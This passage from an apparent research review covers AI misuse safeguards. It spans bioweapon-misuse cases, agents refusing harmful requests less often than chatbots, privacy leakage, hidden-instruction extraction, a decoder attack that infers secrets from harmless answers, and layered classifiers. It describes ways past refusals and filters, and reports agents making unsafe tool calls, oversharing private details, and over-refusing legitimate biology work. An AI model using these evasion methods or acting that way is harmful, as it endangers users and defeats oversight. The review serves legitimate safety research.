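
The Fox Business headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* makes the cases sound more clear-cut than they were. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but its classifiers let through most of the work in the last three of the five cases. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it regards as adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic doesn't consider the five cases evidence that an attack aided by Claude is imminent.

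## What changes when the model is an agent with search and tools?

A model often refuses fewer harmful requests as an agent than as a chatbot, and as an agent it can also use material it never learned. In one test, a small model from 2024 refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. Most of the evidence comes from small open-weight models, and the effects on commercial models are less consistent.

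### What an agent adds

Products such as OpenAI's Deep Research take a question and return a long report. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) divides this work into writing search queries, searching the web, collecting and selecting sources, and writing up the results. Some research agents also store interim findings and earlier searches, which then shape the report.

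Suppose a user asks an agent with search and tools about a dangerous process that the underlying model can describe only in outline. The agent splits the question into topics and searches for each one. One page supplies a detail missing from the model's weights, another supplies the next, and the agent keeps notes on both. Many steps later, it organizes the notes and writes them up, perhaps as one section of a report that also covers history and law.

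A refusal test that uses single questions could miss all of this. If search is off, a vague answer looks safe even though the model might have found the missing detail online. If the test asks the smaller questions separately, it misses any danger in the combined answers and leaves no notes for a later step to use. A model that refuses to write a hazardous passage on request may still write it as the fourth section of a plan it is already carrying out.

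Agents can also take harmful actions, such as sending money or changing a record, even when the same model refuses the request in chat. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models matching requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. Unlike dangerous information, which does harm only if somebody uses it, these actions do harm as soon as the agent takes them. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an agent has started a biological weapons project by itself. It describes the more immediate risk as agents making it easier for people to gather technical literature, combine it and plan.

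### How a fetched page weakens refusals

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested how a web page changes a model's answer to a harmful request. It paired 320 requests from HarmBench with 1,405 real pages, which ranged from opposing the harmful act to enabling it. Eight open-weight models answered under four conditions. The models had 3 to 32 billion parameters and included Llama 3.1 8B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5, both from 2024. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 for a safe refusal to 5 for full compliance.

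| Condition | What happened | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| No page | The model received only the request | 1.80 |
| Page fetched beforehand | The model fetched the page on a harmless instruction, then received the request | 2.44 |
| Page pasted in | The model received the request and the page's text together | 2.47 |
| Agent | The model received the request and the page's address, fetched the page and answered | 2.66 |

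The share of answers scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% with no page to 47.1% for the agent. Most of the increase came from having the text in the context window, since pasting it in produced 0.67 of the 0.86-point rise. Nawal and colleagues attribute part of the rest to "commitment bias", meaning that a model is less likely to refuse a request after fetching a page to carry it out.

Pages that opposed the harmful act, such as those with safety warnings, also raised the average score, from 1.80 to 2.25 (25%). The score rose for seven of the eight models. The harmful details in these answers were often absent from the page, so they must have come from the model. Masking words specific to the subject but leaving the warnings in place made the models refuse again. Pages on unrelated subjects had almost no effect, with an average score of 1.72.

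Nawal and colleagues suggest that a page about a dangerous subject activates related knowledge in the model's weights, whether the page was written for or against it. If so, hazardous content in an agent's answer may not have come from the web, and blocking instructional pages wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

The effect was much smaller on some commercial models, all since superseded. Safety-oriented pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1 points. They raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by 0.39 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 0.61.

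An earlier study, *Safety Devolution in AI Agents* (2025), also attributes the loss of safety mainly to the retrieved text, regardless of how deep or accurate the search was. Reminding the models to refuse did not prevent this loss. The result for unrelated pages suggests that retrieved text has this effect only when it is about the harmful subject.

### Deciding whether to fetch

A model could also refuse before it opens anything. A follow-up, *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), tested seven open-weight models on harmful requests that came with the address of a relevant page. Depending on the model, they fetched the page for 8% to 90% of the requests. When asked only to summarise the same pages, they fetched at least 95% of them. Three commercial models fetched pages for 21% to 44% of the harmful requests.

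After a model fetched a page, an average of 74.5% of its answers were harmful. This figure overstates the effect of fetching itself, because a model probably fetches more often for requests it is already willing to answer. The researchers also chose the page that most supported each harmful act.

A model's written answer did not reliably show what it had done. In about a third of the cases where a model fetched a page for a harmful request, it also wrote a refusal. Mistral-7B fetched a page for only 7.8% of the requests, but it answered many of the others from its weights, so 67.2% of all its answers were harmful. Counting only the harmful answers that followed a fetch would have given a rate of 7.8%.

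Nawal and colleagues also reworded parts of the requests. Replacing the requested act with something neutral changed the fetching rate by 19 percentage points, compared with 8 for replacing the dangerous topic. Safety warnings in the instructions or the tool description reduced harmful fetching by 14.2 points on average. With both warnings, the models still fetched pages for 6% to 72% of the harmful requests.

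### The same model as chatbot and agent

In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B the same requests in both settings, and refusals fell from 58% to 3%. They traced much of the problem to the tool descriptions in the agent's context window. Developers write these descriptions in a structured format of brackets and labelled fields.

Pan and colleagues measured a signal inside the model associated with refusal. The signal was stronger for the harmful request in 92.7% of harmful-harmless pairs in the chatbot, but only 74.0% in the agent. Rewriting the tool descriptions as plain text raised the agent's figure to 88.5%. Padding the chatbot's prompt to the agent's length lowered its figure only to 91.6%, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. The researchers suggest that training on tool use teaches models to associate the structured format with taking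 action. They found the same pattern in two other small open-weight models.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that models able to read images, including proprietary ones, refused harmful requests less often with tools than without. The paper attributes this partly to the original request becoming less prominent as tool results accumulate. Repeating the request and the image just before the final answer partly reversed the drop in refusals.

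### Scoring completed tasks

AgentHarm, a benchmark from 2024, has 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and harassment. According to *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), a judge model scores each run from 0 to 1 for how much of the task the agent completed, and another check tests every message for refusals, because an agent may refuse only after several steps. The score combines harmful writing with harmful actions, so it doesn't separately measure the reproduction of harmful content.

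Developers and researchers still use AgentHarm, but recent results are hard to compare. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the model answered 14% of AgentHarm requests in its thinking mode, compared with 7% of harmful chat requests. Without thinking, it answered 4% of AgentHarm requests and 5% of chat requests. The chat requests came from a different set, so the gap in thinking mode may not be due to the tools. xAI used AgentHarm again for Grok 4.20 in April 2026, but the table of contents of its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) doesn't include it.

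*Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 84.1% of 208 AgentHarm scenarios and GPT-OSS-120B refused 95.5%. Claude counted as refusing only if it called no harmful tools, whereas GPT-OSS received the requests as chat messages and was scored by a keyword search for refusals. GPT-OSS's higher score is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave as an agent.

AgentHarm's tasks are openly malicious, but researchers have also found harmful text in ordinary-looking agent work without adversarial prompts, as *HarmProfile* did.

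### Research agents that write long reports

*Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) tested seven open-weight models on the StrongREJECT requests without jailbreaks, first alone and then as research agents. The attack success rate of QwQ-32B, a 2025 model, rose from 7% alone to 49% as an agent when measured by a search for refusal phrases, and from 0% to 42% when scored by a judge model. The two methods differed much more on Qwen2.5-72B as an agent, at 77% by phrase search and 10% by the judge model. Both methods showed an increase for all seven models, but its size is uncertain.

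Chen and colleagues also examined how dividing work among roles affects refusals. When they asked harmful questions directly, the success rate was 9.9%. Adding a role, such as planner or writing assistant, raised it to between 13% and 22%. Giving each role its own tasks derived from the question raised it to between 51% and 76%. Some of those tasks may have been harmless by themselves, so answering them was not necessarily a failure to refuse.

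Classifiers trained on the model's internal states detected harmfulness accumulating gradually over the search steps. The harmfulness became clear only when the material reached the writing assistant, which still didn't refuse.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, compared 31 systems on hazardous scientific questions. Refusals score 0. Other answers score up to 5, depending on how severe the possible harm is, how usable the answer is and how much it adds to what is easily found elsewhere. WebThinker and DeerFlow are open-source frameworks that turn a model into a research agent:

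| Model | Research agent | Refusals: alone → agent | Average harm: alone → agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 Deep Research | 82.2% → 45.0% | 0.60 → 1.60 |
| o3-mini | DeerFlow | 73.2% → 34.2% | 0.72 → 1.56 |
| o3-mini | WebThinker | 73.2% → 41.7% | 0.72 → 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeerFlow | 53.7% → 25.8% | 1.33 → 1.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | WebThinker | 53.7% → 12.1% | 1.33 → 2.52 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | DeerFlow | 64.9% → 52.5% | 0.98 → 0.66 |
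| Qwen3.5-35B | WebThinker | 64.9% → 59.2% | 0.98 → 1.12 |

Refusals fell in every pair, and average harm rose in all but one. However, the average score of non-refused answers fell in all seven, for example from 3.37 to 2.93 for o3. Average harm rose because the agents answered more often. The comparison is rough, since an agent that refuses less also answers a different mix of questions.

Gemini seems to be an exception. Answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 2.33, while those from Gemini Deep Research averaged 3.01. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that search supplied hazardous knowledge missing from the model's weights. But the published figures for Gemini Deep Research are inconsistent. A refusal rate of 63.1% and an average of 3.01 for its answers would give an overall score of about 1.11, not the reported 1.86.

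This also affects the paper's main result, that research agents scored 32.3% higher on average than standard models. The difference would be about 25% with 1.11 in place of 1.86. The two groups are also built on different models, so the pairs in the table are better evidence of the agent's effect.

### Whether each step is a chance to stop the agent

Agents may be easier to supervise than chatbots in one respect, because an agent leaves a record of its searches, the pages it opened and its notes, while a chatbot's answer can appear all at once. Software or a person can check each step and stop the agent before it writes anything dangerous.

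Some checks make agents refuse more harmful requests. Pan and colleagues added a check that assesses the request against plain-text tool descriptions before any tool runs. Across four models, it raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6%. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful tasks in their original form. With an added safety step and an explicit option to refuse, they refused more than 90% of harmful tasks and still completed 93% and 99% of harmless ones, respectively. Part of the gain may come simply from the refusal option, which the original agents lacked.

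A filter that checks one step at a time can still miss harm that emerges across several steps. In their May study, Nawal and colleagues tested a filter that read the request and the fetched page together. It stopped 86.1% of the harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless ones. When the same risky pages came with a neutral request for a summary, it stopped only 35.0%. The filter would face the same difficulty if an agent split a dangerous question into innocent-looking tasks. A better check would also read the original request and the agent's accumulated notes.

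Stricter checks also interfere with legitimate work. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) found that every safeguard it tested on AgentHarm substantially increased refusals of harmless tasks. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of models and agent software, which refused between 7% and 74% of legitimate biology tasks and between 1% and 62% of tasks with a concealed hazard. Many refused legitimate tasks at least as often as hazardous ones. xAI says that Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the legitimate ones, and that no other model tested scored above 50% on both.

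The record helps only if whoever controls the agent wants to prevent misuse, and monitoring can fail even then. Someone running an open-weight model on their own computer can switch off the checks and delete the record.

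## Can an assistant keep the private information it is given?

An assistant can only partly keep the private information it is given. Leading models usually refuse when asked outright for private information in the context window, but they often include it in work where it doesn't belong. Researchers have also inferred short secret numbers from harmless answers that never mention them, although the experimental conditions favoured the attacker.

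### The same fact, different recipients

Private information can be appropriate to share with some people and not others. Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, published in 2004, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting in which someone first shared the information. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it and whom it is about.

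Suppose Marta Ilves, whose phone number was the earlier example, asks an assistant to book a heart specialist for 10 o'clock on Tuesday. The assistant can read her calendar, medical notes and emails, including one about a disputed bonus. It has to write to the clinic, request sick leave from the human resources (HR) department and decline a colleague's meeting.

| Information | Clinic | HR | Colleague |
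|---|---|---|---|
| She is busy from 10 to 11 on Tuesday | share | share | share |
| The reason is a medical appointment | share | share | withhold |
| Her symptoms and medication | share | withhold | withhold |
| Her disputed bonus | withhold | withhold | withhold |

Even the last row would change if Marta asked the assistant to write to HR about her pay. With a simple rule such as "never mention health", the assistant would keep her health information private but fail to get her an appointment. Benchmarks of inappropriate disclosure therefore measure both whether the assistant withholds what it should and whether it shares what the task requires.

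### What assistants pass on from memory

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested how models use stored memories of past conversations in *CIMemories*. They invented ten people with an average of 147 personal details each, and had models write messages for them, such as a loan application to a bank. In an average task, about seven details were necessary and 84 were inappropriate to share. The researchers did not score the ambiguous ones.

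Some disclosures were plainly out of place. A message to an emergency room mentioned a withheld bonus of $3,500, and one to a landlord gave the date the sender's nursing licence was suspended.

The main score is the share of details that a model reveals at least once where it shouldn't, counting five answers to every task. It ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B, with GPT-5 at 25.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 44.4%. These models all date from 2025 or earlier.

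The score rises with the number of attempts because, as with extraction, each attempt gives every detail another chance to appear. It therefore isn't the chance that a single message leaks something. GPT-5's score was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40, and it reached 25.1% only when the model answered every task five times.

GPT-4o scored well partly because it shared fewer details overall. It included 44% of the necessary details, compared with 57% for GPT-5. Strict privacy instructions also made GPT-5 share fewer details, both inappropriate and necessary. Models could often identify the relevant subject but not the relevant details within it. When writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 shared 81.7% of the necessary financial details but also revealed 14.3% of the unnecessary ones over five answers.

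GPT-5 also supplied the labels, answering as three kinds of people with different attitudes to privacy. The researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. This limits the test to clear cases, but the labels still rely on a model's idea of privacy. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) adds that many of the memories make sense only alongside others, and that a large share of the released labels are blank, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Some of the blanks may be the ambiguous cases that Mireshghallah and colleagues deliberately left out.

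Further training can improve or worsen these results. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports a training method that cut a small model's score on this benchmark from about 26% to under 5% after 48 tasks. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can make it disclose private details unprompted, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

### Harmless memories that add up

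Memories that aren't sensitive on their own can also become sensitive in combination. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who gives an assistant the date of an appointment in one session and mentions a booking code in another. A later session includes a public directory, which shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. Together, the sessions reveal that the user is going to counselling there on that date, though no single session does.

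Yang and colleagues wrote 288 cases of this kind and tested them on six memory systems, using the small model Qwen3.5-9B to write the answers. The tasks did not require the sensitive connection, and the model was instructed not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. Depending on the memory system, it stated the whole connection in at least two of three attempts in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. When the complete conversations were in its context window, it did so in 22.9% of cases.

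The model completed at most about a fifth of the tasks, so a more capable one might behave differently. But an assistant that checks each memory for sensitive content before storing it would miss these cases with any model. Officials have the same problem with compilations of unclassified facts.

### Newer models in shared offices

Larger and more recent models also misjudge what a task needs. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 265 invented workplace scenarios, such as scheduling and assigning work. In each scenario, several people share the system, and the task can be solved correctly without using inappropriate information. In one set-up, a single agent could read everything. In another, each person had a separate agent, and the agents exchanged messages. All the agents had instructions to put privacy first.

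| Model | Inappropriate facts used, one agent | Inappropriate facts used, separate agents | Tasks solved, one agent | Tasks solved, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3% | 11.9% | 76.3% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8% | 9.2% | 73.7% | 59.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.5% | 19.7% | 78.5% | 57.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.1% | 10.4% | 70.4% | 58.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3% | 11.4% | 83.3% | 71.1% |

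A fact counts as used if, in any of three runs, it appears in the notes an agent gathers before deciding or in a message between agents. The final answer might still leave it out, so these percentages don't measure how often facts are disclosed to an outsider. Using separate agents reduced the violations largely because less information circulated, but the agents also solved fewer tasks.

Assistants mostly misuse personal facts that seem relevant to the task. With a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol used only 0.2% of the personal facts unrelated to the task. It used 42.9% of those that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision, and 35.7% of the private details attached to a fact it needed. The reason for Marta's absence is a detail of this last kind, because her calendar entry gives it next to the hours when she is busy.

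When Gupta and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol agents both private and shared memory, the agents sent fewer inappropriate facts in their messages, but information reached people who should not have had access to it more often. The rate of this improper access rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy.

Some of these violations are debatable. Human annotators agreed with 86.5% of the labels for what a task required and 80.6% of the labels for who could see a fact.

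### Confidential instructions and files

Companies put instructions in the context window to set an assistant's rules and describe its tools, and they often want to keep these instructions confidential. OWASP, which publishes lists of common software security risks, includes leaks of such instructions in its 2025 list for language-model applications. According to *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026), a leak can expose an application's internal logic and help attackers plan around its defences.

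*Just Ask* (2026) reports that an automated agent recovered hidden instructions from all 41 commercial models it targeted. Telling a model not to reveal them gave minimal protection. The study counted a recovery as successful if it reached 0.7 on a consistency score, which is weaker evidence than an exact match with the company's own copy. Leaked instructions are still good enough for researchers to use. For example, Mireshghallah and colleagues formatted their test memories with a template that someone had extracted from an OpenAI product.

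An operator should therefore assume that users can read an assistant's instructions. A leaked style guide does little damage, but a leaked patient list, like the one Marta's dentist pasted in, would be a serious breach. Files that an agent loads into its context window, including the notes a personal assistant keeps about its user, carry the same risk.

### Inferring a secret from harmless answers

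The benchmarks above test for private information in the text a model produces. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, asked whether an answer can reveal a secret in the model's context without stating it. They gave eight commercial models a random number and told them to keep it confidential. The models refused all 160 direct requests for it. The researchers then sent harmless requests, many of them for random numbers, and trained small language models, called decoders, to infer the secret from the answers.

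They describe the attack as a game between an attacker and a challenger, who controls the secret:

1. The attacker practises on the public version of the model, using made-up secrets, and learns how its answers vary with the secret.
2. The challenger gives the model a secret that the attacker doesn't know.
3. The attacker sends a limited number of permitted requests and reads the answers.
4. The attacker guesses the answer to a yes-or-no question about the secret, and wins if the guess is right.

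The attacker's best strategy is to pick the value that makes the observed answers most likely:

guess = the value v with the highest P(answer 1 | v) × P(answer 2 | v) × …

Here P(answer 1 | v) is the probability of getting the first answer if the secret is v. Because the probabilities multiply, many slight clues can add up to a confident guess. In the version of the game for numbers, the decoder chooses among ten possible values for each digit.

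The best decoders inferred 100% of the two-digit secrets for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit secrets, they got the whole number right 82% of the time for Opus and 44% for Gemini, while a random guess would be right once in 10,000 tries. For eight-digit secrets, they got 41% of Gemini's individual digits right, compared with 10% by chance, and were most accurate on the first digit.

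GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast were resistant. Decoders could infer single-digit secrets from both, especially Grok, but almost nothing about two-digit ones. Fairoze and colleagues report that neither model leaked above chance at four digits or more. This doesn't quite fit their finding that decoders got the first digit of eight-digit secrets right over 30% of the time for every model except GPT-5.4 nano.

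These are all best-case figures, because the researchers reported whichever combination of request and decoder worked best for each model and length. Structured requests for numbers revealed the most, while open-ended requests revealed almost nothing about two-digit secrets. The two-digit test was also fairly easy because every secret in it had appeared in training, though a real attacker could also train a decoder on all 100 possibilities. The decoder that scored 82% was not trained on the secrets in its test, so it must have learned a more general pattern.

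The attack assumes that the attacker knows how many digits the secret has, because each decoder produces a fixed number of them. It also assumes that the assistant's instructions name the value they protect, since a general request for discretion gives the decoder nothing to detect.

The attacker must also identify the model and pay for the practice. At August 2026 prices, the practice cost about $54 for two-digit secrets on Opus and about $5,000 for the method that reached 82%. The attacker could then reuse the decoder against other assistants built on the same model.

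### How much uncertainty remains

Channel entropy measures how uncertain the attacker still is about a secret after reading the answers, so a lower value means that more has leaked. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. For each digit, the calculation starts from the probability that the decoder gave to the correct value:

remaining uncertainty = −log₂(probability given to the correct digit)

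The researchers average this over the test secrets and add up the results for all the digits. If the answers reveal nothing, the decoder can do no better than give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 0.1. The result is then 3.32 bits per digit, or 6.64 for a two-digit number. If the decoder is always certain and right, the total is 0.

The lowest uncertainty for two-digit secrets was 2.06 bits for Opus 4.6 and 0.54 bits for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An uncertainty of 2.06 bits is equivalent to choosing among about four equally likely numbers instead of 100.

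The decoders could get every secret right and still have some uncertainty left, because a guess can be right without being certain. If a decoder gave the correct digit a probability of 49% in both positions and every other digit less, it would always guess correctly and still have about 2.06 bits of uncertainty. The researchers also picked the best result on each measure separately, so the accuracy and the entropy may come from different decoders.

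### Why protecting a number can reveal it

Fairoze and colleagues propose that a model told to protect a number avoids writing it, even where it would mean nothing. They call this suppression. As a simplified example, suppose a model picks numbers from 00 to 99 evenly at random but never picks the secret. A list of 100 picks will leave out any particular non-secret number about 36% of the time, so one list is weak evidence. The chance that ten such lists all leave out that number is less than 1 in 25,000, so a number missing from all ten is almost certainly the secret.

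Several results support this explanation. When the researchers put other numbers of the same length in the context window, the decoder recovered the protected number far above chance in the leaky models, but recovered the other numbers only at chance. Models that suppressed the secret more also tended to leak more, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the eight models. That correlation mostly reflects the gap between leaky and resistant models, and Opus leaked more than GPT-5.4 despite suppressing its secrets slightly less.

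The decoder's accuracy also depended on the wording of the instructions. It got 64% of Opus's digits right under a long, strict confidentiality policy and 5% under a one-line instruction. The researchers had trained it on answers given under a third wording, so a decoder trained on answers given under the one-line instruction might have done better there. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under all five wordings they tried.

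They also tested OLMo 3 32B, an open model with copies saved at successive stages of training. Channel entropy fell from 2.91 bits at the first stage to 1.37 at the last. Models that follow instructions better may also suppress more, which would explain the drop, but training changes many other things about a model.

In another experiment, the researchers used single-digit secrets and 178 requests from real users, then deleted every digit from the answers. Decoders still beat chance for all six models tested, reaching 61% accuracy for Opus, where chance was 10%. Suppression of the number therefore can't fully explain the result, and the secret must have affected something else about the answers, such as their length, style or subject.

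### Personal memories and a Social Security number

Fairoze and colleagues next tested personal details, using one of the invented people from *CIMemories*. They varied which of 15 details were in Claude Opus 4.6's context window while it wrote ordinary messages. A trained classifier predicted from each message whether a particular detail had been in the context window. For comparison, a language-model judge checked the message's text for the detail, much as disclosure benchmarks do.

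They scored both by advantage, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. A reader that guesses at random scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

| Reader | Present details flagged (true positives) | Absent details flagged (false positives) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 63.8% | 31.9% | 0.319 |
| Text-reading judge | 8.2% | 2.4% | 0.058 |

The classifier found far more of the details than the judge did, but its individual guesses were unreliable. If half the details are present, about a third of its flags are wrong, compared with just under a quarter of the judge's. With its threshold set to match the judge's false-alarm rate, the classifier found 14.0% of the details that were present, 1.7 times as many as the judge.

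In one case, the classifier detected that Opus had been given a detail about reading two books on adoption, although the email Opus wrote was about productivity at work and never mentioned the books. The classifier could only check for details specified in advance, and the experiment covered one model and one person's profile.

In the last experiment, the researchers deliberately attacked a realistic personal agent that had a random nine-digit Social Security number in one of its files. Neither model disclosed the number when asked directly. With crafted prompts, the researchers recovered all nine digits in 52 of 70 trials on Claude Opus 4.6 (74%) and 29 of 70 on Gemini 3.1 Pro (41%). The attack worked at least once at every context size they tried, up to 256,000 tokens.

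Claude also wrote the number out in full in 69 of its 70 trials, while Gemini never did. A simple search of the output could catch a number written in full. This experiment shows how vulnerable the agents were to manipulation, so it provides little evidence about what leaks in ordinary use.

### A secret word in a story

*Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, May 2026) found a similar effect that needs no trained decoder. Holtzman and West gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in the stories, but its theme often did. When the secret was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about a stringed instrument and its bow.

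A second copy of the model then read two stories and picked the one written with a given secret word. For five of the seven models, the copy chose correctly 64% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Naming the word outright was harder. With up to 20 guesses per story, the copy named 14 of 30 words for Claude Opus 4.6 but only one for GPT-5.4.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly below 50%, at 42% and 45%. Holtzman and West take this to mean that the models steered their stories away from the secret. The evidence is clearer under a stricter instruction to avoid anything associated with the word, when six of the seven models scored well below 50%. GPT-5.4 fell to 8.8%, so a reader who reversed every choice would have been right 91% of the time. As with the secret numbers, the avoidance was a clue. When the secret was "patience", for example, Opus wrote about a man who smashes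 a plate and speeds away in his car.

Short jokes showed no leakage. Accuracy stayed between 46% and 55%, partly because models tend to repeat stock jokes; Opus told the same one for 11 of the 15 secrets. Only one of the five models tested on five-paragraph essays clearly leaked secrets in them.

The smallest models' stories showed little or no leakage, while larger models in the same two families reached 83% to 84%. However, the prompts contained almost nothing besides the secret and the task. In a longer prompt, other material might influence the story more.

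### What this means for assistants in use

Ordinary oversharing is a more immediate problem than the subtler traces. It requires no attacker or special equipment, and researchers have found it in models released in 2026. To exploit the traces, someone needs the right kind of answers from a known model and some idea of what the secret looks like.

Realistic conditions also weaken the number attack. When Fairoze and colleagues moved a two-digit secret from a prominent instruction to a line in a memory file, surrounded by other numbers, exact recovery fell from 38% to 3% for Opus and from 49% to 1% for GPT-5.4, which is chance level. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it stayed around 60%. With four digits in the same kind of file, recovery was 0.3% for Opus and 1.2% for Gemini. These rates are at least 30 times chance, but an attacker would need many attempts, so a bank that blocks a card after a few wrong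 PINs would usually stop them.

Newer models may leak more or less than these, and nobody has published the same experiments on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Fairoze and colleagues argue that leakage grows with capability, but one correlation they offer in support loses statistical significance if either of two models is left out.

If an assistant has to use a private value but doesn't need to read it, the safest design keeps the value out of the context window. For example, ordinary software can insert a card number into a form after the model has filled in the rest, so the model's output can't depend on the number.

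This doesn't work for information the assistant has to reason about. Marta's assistant can't describe her symptoms to the clinic without reading them. But it doesn't need them to decline her colleague's meeting, so for that task the operator could give it a calendar that shows only when she is busy. In one set of tasks in *PiSAs*, GPT-5.6 Sol committed far fewer violations when it received a cleaned-up version of each necessary fact, along with a warning about the private details. Somebody still has to decide in advance what each task requires, and the models often get that judgement wrong.

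## How well do refusals, filters and account checks hold?

Refusals, filters and account checks stop most dangerous requests, and breaking the best-defended services now takes skilled testers hours of work. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has found a way past the defences of every system it has examined. Defences are strongest against requests about biological weapons, where they also block legitimate research.

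### One request, five layers

If someone with an ordinary account asks a hosted chatbot how to make a virus more dangerous, up to five layers of protection may block a useful answer.

In refusal training, developers train the chatbot itself on harmful requests, including jailbreaks, until it declines them. The model can read the whole conversation, but it can't check who the user is, and a jailbreak acts on the same model that decides whether to refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic tested refusal training on a sample of prompts from people trying to break its safeguards. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without refusal training and about 14% on a model with it.

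A safeguard classifier is a separate model that checks the prompt, so it may block a prompt that gets past the chatbot's own refusals. But it can miss a request that looks harmless by itself. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a biology classifier that judged each message separately, and warns that harmful content spread thinly over a conversation could stay below the classifier's threshold in every message.

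Another classifier checks the answer while the chatbot writes it, and can cut it off partway. This catches dangerous answers to innocent-looking questions. A classifier that reads only the answer can miss harm that is clear only from the question, so Anthropic has developed an "exchange classifier", which reads both. Neither kind would detect an answer that leaks a secret without stating it.

Account monitoring looks for patterns across conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company is less concerned about one dangerous answer than about persistent probing, because someone making a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help. OpenAI can restrict or ban the account of a user who keeps asking. It can also switch the model to a stricter setting for that user.

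Account monitoring can catch what classifiers let through. Anthropic's classifiers didn't block the grant application on orthopoxviruses, but the company later noticed that the account came from a reselling service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors*. Monitoring works poorly against someone who asks only once, spreads requests over several accounts, or uses a service that keeps no records. It can also come too late, as when a company suspended a GAO investigator's account after the test had ended.

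With verified access, the company gives its most hazardous help only to people whose identity and employer it has checked. This would exclude the stranger, but a verified scientist with bad intentions might still get that help, as might a thief using a verified scientist's account.

### How much a second layer adds

Suppose 10,000 dangerous requests reach a service with two layers, each of which misses 5% of them. The first layer misses 500. What happens next depends on how much the layers' failures overlap:

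- If the failures are independent, the second layer misses 5% of the 500, so 25 requests get through (0.25%).
- If both layers miss exactly the same requests, all 500 get through (5%), and the second layer adds nothing.
- If the second layer misses 30% of the 500, then 150 get through (1.5%).

In practice, the failures of different layers usually overlap in part. They overlap because developers train the layers on similar examples and apply similar rules about what is dangerous. Some requests are also hard for any layer to classify, such as one that would suit either a vaccine project or a weapons project. But the layers differ in their inputs and training, so one can catch some of what another misses.

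Developers try to increase these differences. OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that they are less likely to fail together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared two kinds of classifier used at Anthropic. One is a text classifier, a language model that reads the text, and the other is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers inside the chatbot's own network as it writes. On about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with a text classifier's. Combining a probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers.

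In the earlier *Constitutional Classifiers* test, a classifier on the prompt cut the attack success rate from 14% to 2%, and adding another on the answer cut it to 0.5%. The answer classifier missed about a quarter of the attacks that had beaten the other layers. If it misses a smaller share of attacks overall, attacks that beat the other layers are more likely than others to beat it too.

These calculations treat the requests as fixed. A persistent attacker keeps changing the request until it gets past every layer, so multiplying miss rates overstates how well a service resists such an attacker.

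### The strongest evidence on classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic ran a bounty programme in which participants attacked four versions of the company's classifiers. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most dangerous questions in a field. They had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

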